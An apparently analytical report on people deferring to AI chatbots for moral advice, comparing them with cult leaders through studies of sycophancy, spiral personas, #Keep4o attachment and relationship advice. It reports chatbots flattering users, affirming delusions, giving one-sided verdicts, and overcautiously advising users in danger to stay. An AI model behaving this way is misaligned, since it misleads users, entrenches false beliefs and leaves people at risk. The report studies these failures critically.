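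Participants found the chatbot much more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 standard deviations, and also more convincing. Yet they promised less money on average after talking to it (£25.80) than after talking to a person (£28.30) or getting no advice (£30.40). These differences could easily be due to chance, but the evidence that the chatbot had no effect is also fairly weak, especially in the comparison with no advice.

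The chatbot probably had so little effect because it mostly went along with people. It endorsed what the participant was doing in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When the researchers asked the same model the donation question directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversation it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36.

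The experiment by Maier and colleagues shows that an agreeable adviser may change little, but not that people resist AI advice. They cite a 2024 experiment by Leib and colleagues in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a human or an AI system. An agreeable adviser can also do harm that a donation does not measure, by making someone more confident in a bad decision they had already made.

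### Who trusts AI advisers, and who asks them

People's stated trust in AI advisers varies between studies. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four experiments with more than 2,600 people, who trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Participants in the donation study trusted the AI more. One likely reason is that their human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525.

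People may also distrust the idea of an AI adviser more than the advice it gives. In a 2023 test described by Knowledge at Wharton, participants did not know whether advice came from ChatGPT or from the philosopher who writes the New York Times' ethics column. They preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6 percent of the time. Even ethics professors and clergy did not find the columnist's advice more useful.

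*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, reports two surveys of 695 Americans in 2025. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, even though religious people already have scripture and clergy to consult. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

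Religious people seem to ask chatbots for moral advice more often mainly because they seek more moral advice in general. They also turned more often to 13 other sources that were neither religious nor AI, and this accounted for most of the link. A belief that chatbots have moral authority accounted for some of the rest. General respect for authority made no difference once the researchers controlled for the other factors. Surveys like these can't establish causes, and some of the pattern may come from people who choose high numbers on every question. But if the pattern is real, many of these users have other advisers who could contradict the chatbot.

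### What people ask Claude to decide

Experiments do not show how often people hand over their moral judgment in ordinary life. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for examples in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models rate and summarise the conversations, so outsiders can't check the originals.

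One of the study's main measures is "value judgment distortion potential", the risk that a chatbot's values will replace the user's own. Another is authority projection, in which a user treats an AI system as a superior whose judgment overrides their own. The study rates each from none to severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Level | Value judgment distortion potential | Rate | Authority projection | Rate |
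|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | User sometimes asks for an opinion on values but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 | User treats the AI as the expert on some subjects | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | User regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | 1 in 210 | User regularly ranks its judgment above their own | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | User systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 | User submits to it as a sovereign or divine authority | 1 in 3,900 |

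Only the severe level of the first scale comes close to habitual moral deference. It is rare, at 1 in 2,100 conversations, but that would still be about 48,000 conversations a day at Sharma and colleagues' illustrative figure of 100 million.

The study's rates are rough estimates. In a check against human raters, more than 95 percent of the AI model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but being within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. If the model wrongly rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would produce about as many severe cases as the study found. Oddly, the study also found more cases of severe authority projection than moderate.

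That last figure covers several kinds of conversation. In one group, users called Claude "Master", "owner" or "guru", asked permission for basic decisions, and said things like "you know better than me". (The quotations are illustrative, not word for word.) They asked about daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety, and some asked Claude to command or punish them. But in the most common pattern among the 539 conversations the researchers examined, users treated Claude as an expert or mentor. In the next most common, the user played the master and Claude the servant, the opposite of what the researchers were looking for. Other conversations were role-play. Probably far fewer people seriously took Claude for a guru than the rate suggests.

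The conversations about right and wrong are less striking but probably matter more. Users asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told the user to leave. Some of these conversations ran to 200 exchanges, and users rarely pushed back. Anthropic says these users were not passively manipulated, because they had asked for a verdict and Claude gave one. The users did ask, but Claude had heard only one side of each relationship and could have declined to judge.

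The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions got more approval than average, so a company that trained its models on these ratings alone could make the problem worse. However, each rating covers a whole conversation, so people may have liked the help in general and not the moral verdicts. The risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether people were using Claude differently or different people were leaving ratings.

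In the main sample, the researchers found signs that some users had adopted false beliefs (0.048 percent of conversations) or acted against their own values (0.018 percent). They found no case in which a user's values had been distorted. This is weak reassurance, because they could detect such a change only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation. Someone who had fully adopted Claude's values would see nothing to complain about, and someone who realised it a year later would have little reason to tell Claude. The conversations that users had rated did contain some signs of distorted values. Users gave these conversations low ratings, as expected, since the usual sign is an expression of regret.

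### Spiral personas

Because the Claude study examined each conversation separately, it could not show whether users were forming groups. Some ChatGPT users were. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), by the software engineer Adele Lopez, describes people who believed their chatbot had "awakened" and become conscious, and who then found one another online. Lopez called the chatbots' characters "spiral personas" because they repeatedly used spirals as a symbol of consciousness and unity.

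Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, and possibly thousands, as well as a few other websites. She did this by hand, in case an AI assistant distorted the results. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, nearly all of them traceable to ChatGPT and probably to GPT-4o. A typical case went roughly like this:

1. In April, the user reported that an entity had emerged in their chats, sometimes after they had pasted in a prompt designed to produce one.
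2. In May, the user and the persona began posting together as a "dyad", with the chatbot writing most of the text. The user's earlier interests dropped out of the account.
3. From June, the pair took up a project. They might share prompts to awaken more personas, start a forum, write a manifesto about "Spiralism" or campaign for AI rights.

When Lopez tried a few of the shared prompts on a newer model, about half produced a similar persona. She thought heavy cannabis or psychedelic use, mental illness or neurodivergence, brain injury and an interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. Most cases did not involve psychosis, and some seemed harmless or even helpful. But she judged most of them harmful because the persona reinforced the user's false beliefs, so she compared it to a parasite.

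The press soon called Spiralism a cult, or "cult-like", as in The Week's *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*. Lopez rejected the word in an interview with Rolling Stone. According to Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising*, she argued that the AI systems were not acting together and that people were organising themselves around their own chats. She seems right, since she describes forums and shared symbols but no leader who could give orders to the whole group and no rules that kept members from leaving.

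Lopez's evidence shows that the pattern existed, but not how common it was. She searched for people who posted about their personas, so she would have missed those who had the same experience and said nothing. Since the chatbot wrote most of the posts, it is also hard to know what the users believed. One commenter on the article objected that it treated people as hosts for a strange kind of text and neglected their reasons. Someone who believes that a conscious being is trapped in a chatbot might well campaign for its rights out of misguided kindness, and not because the chatbot has told them what is right. Lopez replied that altruism was part of it, but that the personas also gave people an inflated sense of their own importance.

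The Claude study offers some independent support for that reply. In one group of its conversations, users claimed to be prophets or divine beings and Claude agreed. It is still uncertain whether chatbots create such beliefs or give an outlet to people already prone to them. Stevie Chancellor, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, thinks both can happen.

Many users of spiral personas recovered without organised help. Lopez found that they often recovered abruptly when the chatbot produced a falsehood too blatant to believe. The phenomenon declined noticeably after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025, and some users went back to posting about their old interests. Others mourned the model as they would a dead friend or lover and campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days.

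## Where the comparison with AI advisers holds and where it fails

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, restored it within days and retired it permanently six months later. Nobody had that kind of control over Shoko Asahara. But an AI adviser can advise millions of people at once, which Asahara could not, so it might be much easier to control than a guru and still do more harm.

Suppose Ruth wants to know whether to cut off her brother Daniel, who borrowed money from their mother, never repaid it and shouts at people during family dinners. If she belonged to a high-control group she would ask its leader, but she asks a chatbot.

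### What the record of cults warns against

On one view, Ruth should not let anyone settle this for her, however wise the adviser. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) collects several philosophers' arguments for this view. Hills argues that someone else's verdict is little help with the next case, such as a sister who starts behaving badly. By deferring, Ruth also misses the practice that builds good character, which the paper compares to skipping leg day at the gym. The philosopher Iskra Fileva adds that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment. Priests, parents and philosophers can all be wrong, and someone who just defers to them leaves others to check their views.

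Landes, Voinea and Uszkai also worry about deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of use. People who always follow satellite navigation get worse at finding their way. If Ruth always takes questions about her family to a chatbot and then loses access to it, she will be no better at judging them herself than when she started. Germany's Catholics may have been in a similar position in 1933, when the bishops withdrew their warnings against Hitler.

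The opposing view is that the record warns only against authorities who answer to nobody. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost everyone defers to somebody on some moral questions, usually without terrible results.
2. In the worst cases, followers could not easily leave, heard no other voice they trusted, and had no way to remove the leader.
3. Those conditions explain why deference ended in disaster there and not elsewhere.
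4. So people should fix the conditions and need not give up deference.

Step 3 is the weak point. Researchers seldom study groups in which followers deferred and nothing went wrong, so nobody knows how often deference is harmless. The churches that concealed abuse also had superiors who could remove a priest, but this did not protect the children.

History cannot settle the dispute, because the disasters nearly always combined deference with an authority that nobody could check. But the second view explains why similar habits led to mass death in Jonestown and did no serious harm in most other churches. The best arguments for the first view concern what Ruth loses even if the advice is good, and they do not depend on cults. How much she loses depends on how often she asks. Deferring on one hard question is unlikely to ruin her judgment. The evidence on deskilling that Landes, Voinea and Uszkai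 cite comes from navigation, not ethics.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes a compromise for questions on which AI systems outperform human experts: a person should treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others, not as a replacement for their own judgment. Joseph Raz, by contrast, would let a legitimate authority's directive replace that judgment. Under this compromise, Ruth would weigh the chatbot's answer along with what she knows about Daniel, including things she never typed. That is sensible, but in the experiments on moral advice, a recommendation without reasons often influenced people about as much as one with reasons, so Ruth may give the answer more weight than she intends.

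### Bostrom's argument for deferring to a better-informed mind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much bolder case for deference in *Superintelligence* (2014), while discussing what goals people should give to an AI system far more intelligent than they are. He argued that we should defer to such a system's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs would probably be truer than ours on most topics. He applied this to values too. We may not know what we truly want or what is morally right, so we could give the system some of the work of finding out.

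The argument is strong for factual questions. Parts of Ruth's problem are factual, such as whether Daniel is likely to repay the money and how often people who cut off a brother regret it ten years later. A system that had learned from thousands of families might predict these things much better than she can. But her decision also depends on how much she owes a brother who behaves badly, and whether her peace at dinner is worth their mother's grief. No later event will show that she answered those questions correctly.

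This makes it hard to extend the argument from facts to values. People can learn to trust an AI system on mathematics because a computer can check its proofs. On moral questions, they face Nguyen's problem that it takes good judgment to recognise good judgment. Bostrom's defenders could reply that a mind that is right about everything people can check is probably right about the rest. That reply has some force, but French veterans made a similar inference about Marshal Pétain. A superintelligence would have a far broader record than a general, but that record still wouldn't cover the moral question people were asking it to answer.

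An AI adviser could also know what is right without caring about it. It could understand exactly what Ruth ought to do and still advise her to do something else. Bostrom himself warned that a superintelligence would not necessarily share values such as benevolent concern for others. His answer is to make finding and serving our considered values part of the system's goal. But people would have to build in that goal correctly before they could safely defer to the system, so they could not rely on deference to get the goal right.

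Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* argues that a life of ready-made answers, even correct ones, would lack something important, because struggling with a choice and learning from mistakes are part of a good life. This is its reply to the case for deferring to AI, which is that people neglect distant suffering, have confused moral intuitions, fail to coordinate and cannot satisfy their own preferences. The reply is persuasive about Ruth's own life, but less so when a mistake harms somebody else, as it does with David Enoch's voter.

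The essay's other objection is harder to answer. If an AI system shapes people's preferences while claiming to satisfy them, their satisfaction is poor evidence that it has advised them well. Ruth might be content with her decision a year later only because she spent that year talking to the chatbot that recommended it.

### Leaders and AI advisers, feature by feature

Today's chatbots are not Bostrom's superintelligence, and their relationship with users differs from a leader's with followers in several ways.

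| Feature | Charismatic leader | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads whom | The leader takes a position and followers adopt it | The adviser often adjusts its answer to the user |
| Setting | A community that watches its members | Usually a private chat |
| Interest behind the advice | The leader's appetite for money, sex, power or devotion | The developer's need for revenue and returning users |
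| Reach | One group | Millions of people who receive similar advice |
| Checks | Outsiders can rarely test what he tells followers | Researchers can test it, and the developer can log and alter it |

Zablocki suggested finding out who leads by watching who changes position first. With a chatbot, the adviser often changes first. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how an older version of Claude went back and forth after a user who had asked whether their texts were clingy objected to its answer. The company found sycophancy in 9 percent of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and in 25 percent of those about relationships, which would be roughly 1,100 conversations. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not.

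Agreement of this kind can affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models of the time, given general requests for advice, endorsed what the user had done 47 percent more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. It included only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models still cleared the poster in 51 percent of cases.

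In their most realistic experiment, 800 people each talked to a chatbot, over eight rounds, about a real quarrel from their own lives. One version of the chatbot was made sycophantic and the other was not. The sycophantic version mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. People who talked to it rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to do things like apologise. They also trusted it more. The experiment seems to have had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may come from the franker version making people more willing to make peace. Either way, Ruth would probably prefer the version that is less likely to help her repair things with Daniel.

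Chatbots can still influence users, since people in other experiments changed their answers when an AI system recommended something. A chatbot may sway users who are undecided and agree with those who have already made up their minds. If Ruth writes that she is torn, its answer may decide the matter, but if she writes that she has had enough of Daniel, it may repeat her own view and she may mistake that for a second opinion.

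Because the setting is private, no fellow members watch what she does or shun her if she ignores the advice. But nobody else is there to object, either. A cousin who heard the chatbot's advice might point out that Daniel lost his job last month. In one of Milgram's experiments, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the maximum shock when two fellow teachers refused to go on.

Ruth also knows her cousin well enough to allow for his biases. A chatbot's answer, by contrast, hides its human sources and seems to come from something above human limits, the anthropologist Webb Keane argues in the University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?*. He compares chatbots to oracles, which also gave answers without showing their sources. He was describing early chatbots, which he found too clear and decisive, and his complaint about single confident answers fits many later ones poorly.

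A guru who advised Ruth to cut off her brother might want her isolated, because a member with no one outside the group is easier to keep. An AI developer gains nothing in particular from Daniel's absence. It does want Ruth to come back, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the sycophantic version. This commercial interest is much milder than Jim Jones's appetites, but it favours agreeing with the user in every conversation. Companies sometimes act against it, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users too much (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*).

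An AI adviser looks more dangerous than a guru because it can reach far more people. Suppose a million people a year ask one model a question like Ruth's, and its advice wrongly leads 2 percent of them, or 20,000 people, to break with a relative. A guru who gives the same bad advice to all of his 1,000 followers causes at most 1,000 such breaks. A million separate human advisers would also make mistakes, but in different directions. Cosmos Institute adds that if too many people act on one decision rule, society loses the variety of experiments from which it learns.

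The same scale helps once someone finds a fault. A researcher can put Ruth's question to a model a thousand times and change only one detail, for example by telling the story from Daniel's side. Nobody could do that with Asahara. A developer can also release a retrained model to all its users at once, while no church has ever retrained all its clergy at once. After finding sycophancy in its models' relationship advice, Anthropic trained newer models on invented examples of the problem. It then tested them on the openings of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and the rate in relationship advice was half that of the previous version. The company concedes that it cannot tell how much of the drop came from the new training, and its own models did the grading.

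But a developer can also make the advice worse overnight, or change it without users noticing. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch from the user's chosen model to another when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. Ruth could have started a conversation about Daniel with one adviser and finished it with another. A developer's power over what its adviser recommends resembles that of Weber's charismatic leader, who could create new obligations by announcing them, except that the developer does not need to announce its changes.

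### Switching is cheap, but attachment is not

Leaving looks easier for Ruth than for anyone else in this report, because she can open a rival chatbot in a minute without losing her home, job or family. What happened to GPT-4o suggests that some users would still find it very hard to leave.

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o over the next week or so. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described being in full grief.

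Lai explains the protest with Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice. Someone who loses a tool can switch to a competitor, but these users thought their companion existed only inside one company's model, so they could only complain. Posts that described the change as forced or imposed were also more likely to demand rights (52 percent, against about 15 percent of the others), though only 31 posts used such strong language.

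The complaints led OpenAI to restore the model within days. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model on February 13, users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). This time it went ahead, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand, because the company had restored the model only for paying customers. If OpenAI had even 500 million users, 0.1 percent would be 500,000 people.

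Wu collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts up to March 2026 and concluded that, for users, a newer version is not necessarily a replacement. Both studies looked only at people who joined the campaign, and Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, so neither shows how common such attachment was. They also provide little evidence about moral deference, since people can grieve for a companion without ever having let it decide what was right. The posts do show that a product with no rules against leaving can create something like the emotional exit costs that Zablocki described.

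High-control groups punish members who try to leave, but in this case the adviser was taken away from people who wanted to keep it. Their attachment then became an obstacle to oversight. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that people may fight the removal of a model tuned to their emotions, which makes their attachment a safety concern. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) suggests that regulators may have limited time to act before too many people grow attached. Jones's followers once picketed a newspaper until it dropped a series about him. The #Keep4o users had no leader directing them, but they too defended the source they relied on, in their case against the people who could withdraw it.

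Lai recommends planning for the end of such relationships, with archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a companion over to a new one. These measures would soften the loss, but they could also prolong the dependence, since a user who takes Rui to another company continues the relationship with Rui.

### Will an AI adviser tell people to leave?

An adviser can also affect whether someone escapes from another person. Suppose Ruth lives with Daniel, and besides shouting, he reads her messages and has threatened her. Now the danger is that the chatbot will be too slow to tell her to leave.

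In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared four models' advice with the top-rated human comments on 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum. He gave each model only the text of the post. He then counted words such as "leave" and "divorce" and words such as "stay", "communicate" and "forgive", and calculated the share that favoured leaving. He also singled out 153 posts on which at least 70 percent of the human comments leaned towards leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety.

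| Source of advice | All posts | The 153 clearest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top human comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the clearest posts, the models averaged 0.46, about half the human figure. They seemed to recognise the harm, since they used terms like "red flag" about as often as people did. But when a woman's husband timed her trips to the grocery store, commenters told her to start making an exit plan, while GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

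The measure is a ratio of words rather than a count of recommendations, so an answer that told Ruth to leave tonight and communicate only through a lawyer would score 0.5, even though it recommends leaving. Van Nuenen had two people compare 50 pairs of answers, and whenever both saw a clear difference, they agreed on which answer leaned more towards leaving. This makes the general direction believable, even if "half the human rate" is too exact.

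Van Nuenen argues that the models cap their advice to leave however clear the situation is, because the gap between their scores and the human scores widens as human consensus grows. His figures only partly support this. He chose the clearest posts by how strongly people favoured leaving, so the human score was bound to rise. The models' average also rose, from about 0.30 to 0.46, proportionally as much as the human score. Their advice seems to have shifted with the severity of the case, but from a much more cautious starting point.

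The forum is not a reliable standard either. Its voting system rewards blunt verdicts, and its members hear only one side and never find out whether the person could afford to leave. Van Nuenen acknowledges these limits and does not recommend that models imitate the forum. The models he tested were small and cheap, and none came from Anthropic. When he asked models to answer as a member of the forum would, the gap between their advice and the forum's on leaving shrank by 38 percent, so at least part of their caution was a default rather than an inability.

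These results seem to conflict with the evidence on sycophancy, but models may well endorse what users have already done while avoiding responsibility for a drastic new step. If so, Ruth would hear that she was right if she had cut Daniel off last week, but that she should try talking to him if she was still deciding. Researchers could test this by giving models two versions of the same story, one in which the user has already acted and one in which she is still deciding. For a woman in danger, the cautious answer is the worse mistake, because a leader who wants to keep his followers gives much the same advice.

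### Asking a second chatbot

Ruth could ask three chatbots instead of one. As with churches and clubs, this helps only if the advisers are independent, and different companies may train their models on much of the same text and reward them for responding in similar ways. Van Nuenen's results show that models can disagree and still share a bias. When four models sorted the posts into 70 categories, all four chose the same category for only 17.8 percent of them. One model might label a post a violated boundary while another labelled it an ordinary family conflict. But all four favoured leaving less than the human comments did.

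If three chatbots all tell Ruth to have a calm conversation, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same advice given separately by three friends, though it may make her feel just as sure.

People remain the more useful rival advisers, particularly those who know Daniel. In Anthropic's sample, 22 percent of users mentioned seeking support elsewhere, including from friends, family and professionals. The true share is probably higher, since people have no reason to list their other advisers to a chatbot. Some users also said they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. The chatbot may be their only adviser, so telling them to consult someone else may not help.

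### Who oversees the adviser

Unlike Asahara, an AI adviser is overseen by a company that can read its instructions, retrain it and switch it off, though it is harder to say who oversees the company.

Written standards are a start. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The document mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, and its aims include honest guidance that preserves the user's autonomy. The company says it has begun to report on how well its models follow these principles. A public text gives Ruth something outside the adviser to judge it by. Aum's precepts could not do this once Asahara alone decided when they applied. But Anthropic wrote the constitution, can rewrite it and does most of the checking of whether its models follow it.

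Outside scrutiny exists but is limited. University researchers, including van Nuenen and Cheng's team, tested several companies' models and published unflattering results. But van Nuenen knew only what the companies publish about how the models were trained, so he could measure the models' caution but not establish its cause. Researchers also cannot withdraw a model, however badly it performs.

Of the features that mattered in churches, the power to remove the adviser is the strongest with AI advisers, as GPT-4o's withdrawal showed, though the company itself holds that power. Records are also far more detailed than any diocese kept, but privacy rightly keeps most of them from outsiders. Complaints are the weakest part. Ruth can press a thumbs-down button if she dislikes an answer, but if the chatbot wrongly persuades her that Daniel is dangerous, it harms Daniel, who never saw the conversation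 and can't rate the answer.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about much larger decisions than Ruth's. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare handing over authority to adopting self-driving cars. They say that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

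Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using judgments derived from human values. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI would.

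Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball said it was extraordinarily common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios had blurred the difference between an AI system governing society and one completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’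 free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks, although Castro reports that he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight. Axios stood by its story.

The argument from self-driving cars works for cars because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count them. It gets weaker as people disagree more about the goal. Nobody keeps statistics on how many people were right to cut off a brother, and counting how many later regretted it would not show whether they were right. Distributing an economy's resources according to what people deserve is closer to Ruth's problem than to driving.

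Amodei's distinction is also sound but leaves out moral advice. A chatbot that answers Ruth does not govern her, and she still has to make the phone call. But if millions of people regularly took such answers as final, AI systems would have great influence over how people treat each other, without any parliament having voted for it. Democratic oversight of governments would not stop that, and the executives who promise to keep humans in control have not explained how they would.

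### Advisers that inspire and do not command

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai propose changing how the adviser talks. They distinguish "authority machines", which tell people what to do, from "inspiration machines", which help them work it out. In their example, a man who notices rain can tell his friend that it is raining or point at the window. She learns the same fact either way, but if he points, she sees it for herself and doesn't have to trust him.

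An authority machine would tell Ruth to cut Daniel off, while an inspiration machine might ask what he would have to change for her to want him at dinner, or point out that she has described the money in detail but barely mentioned the shouting. It could also make a claim, as long as she treated the claim as something to argue with. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai favour a design that asks users Socratic questions. They add that it does not need to be an expert, since people can learn from a remark even when the speaker had no idea it was useful.

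The proposal answers both readings of the record quite well. Ruth gets practice and may come to understand her own reasons, and a biased adviser does less damage if she does not take its word. But the design depends on her attitude, as the proposal acknowledges. If she sees the chatbot as an authority, she will hear a pointed question as an instruction, and if she thinks it is only guessing, she will ignore it. Questions also steer users, since "What would you lose without him?" and "What has he cost you?" lead to different decisions, and a user may find this influence harder to notice than that of a plain recommendation.

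Nobody has yet shown that such advisers improve people's judgment. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people with a real family conflict to a chatbot that gives verdicts or one that asks questions. A month later, everyone would work through an unfamiliar dilemma alone. If the people who had answered questions could explain their decisions better than the other group, and could say what would change their minds, they would have learned something they could use without the chatbot.

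Companies would also have to sell these advisers to people who want an answer. And questions are the wrong response to some users. If Daniel has threatened Ruth, asking her to reflect on what family means to her repeats the fault van Nuenen found, and she may take the question as a reason to stay. A good adviser would tell her plainly that she is in danger, explain how to get out, and wait until she is safe to discuss whether to forgive him.
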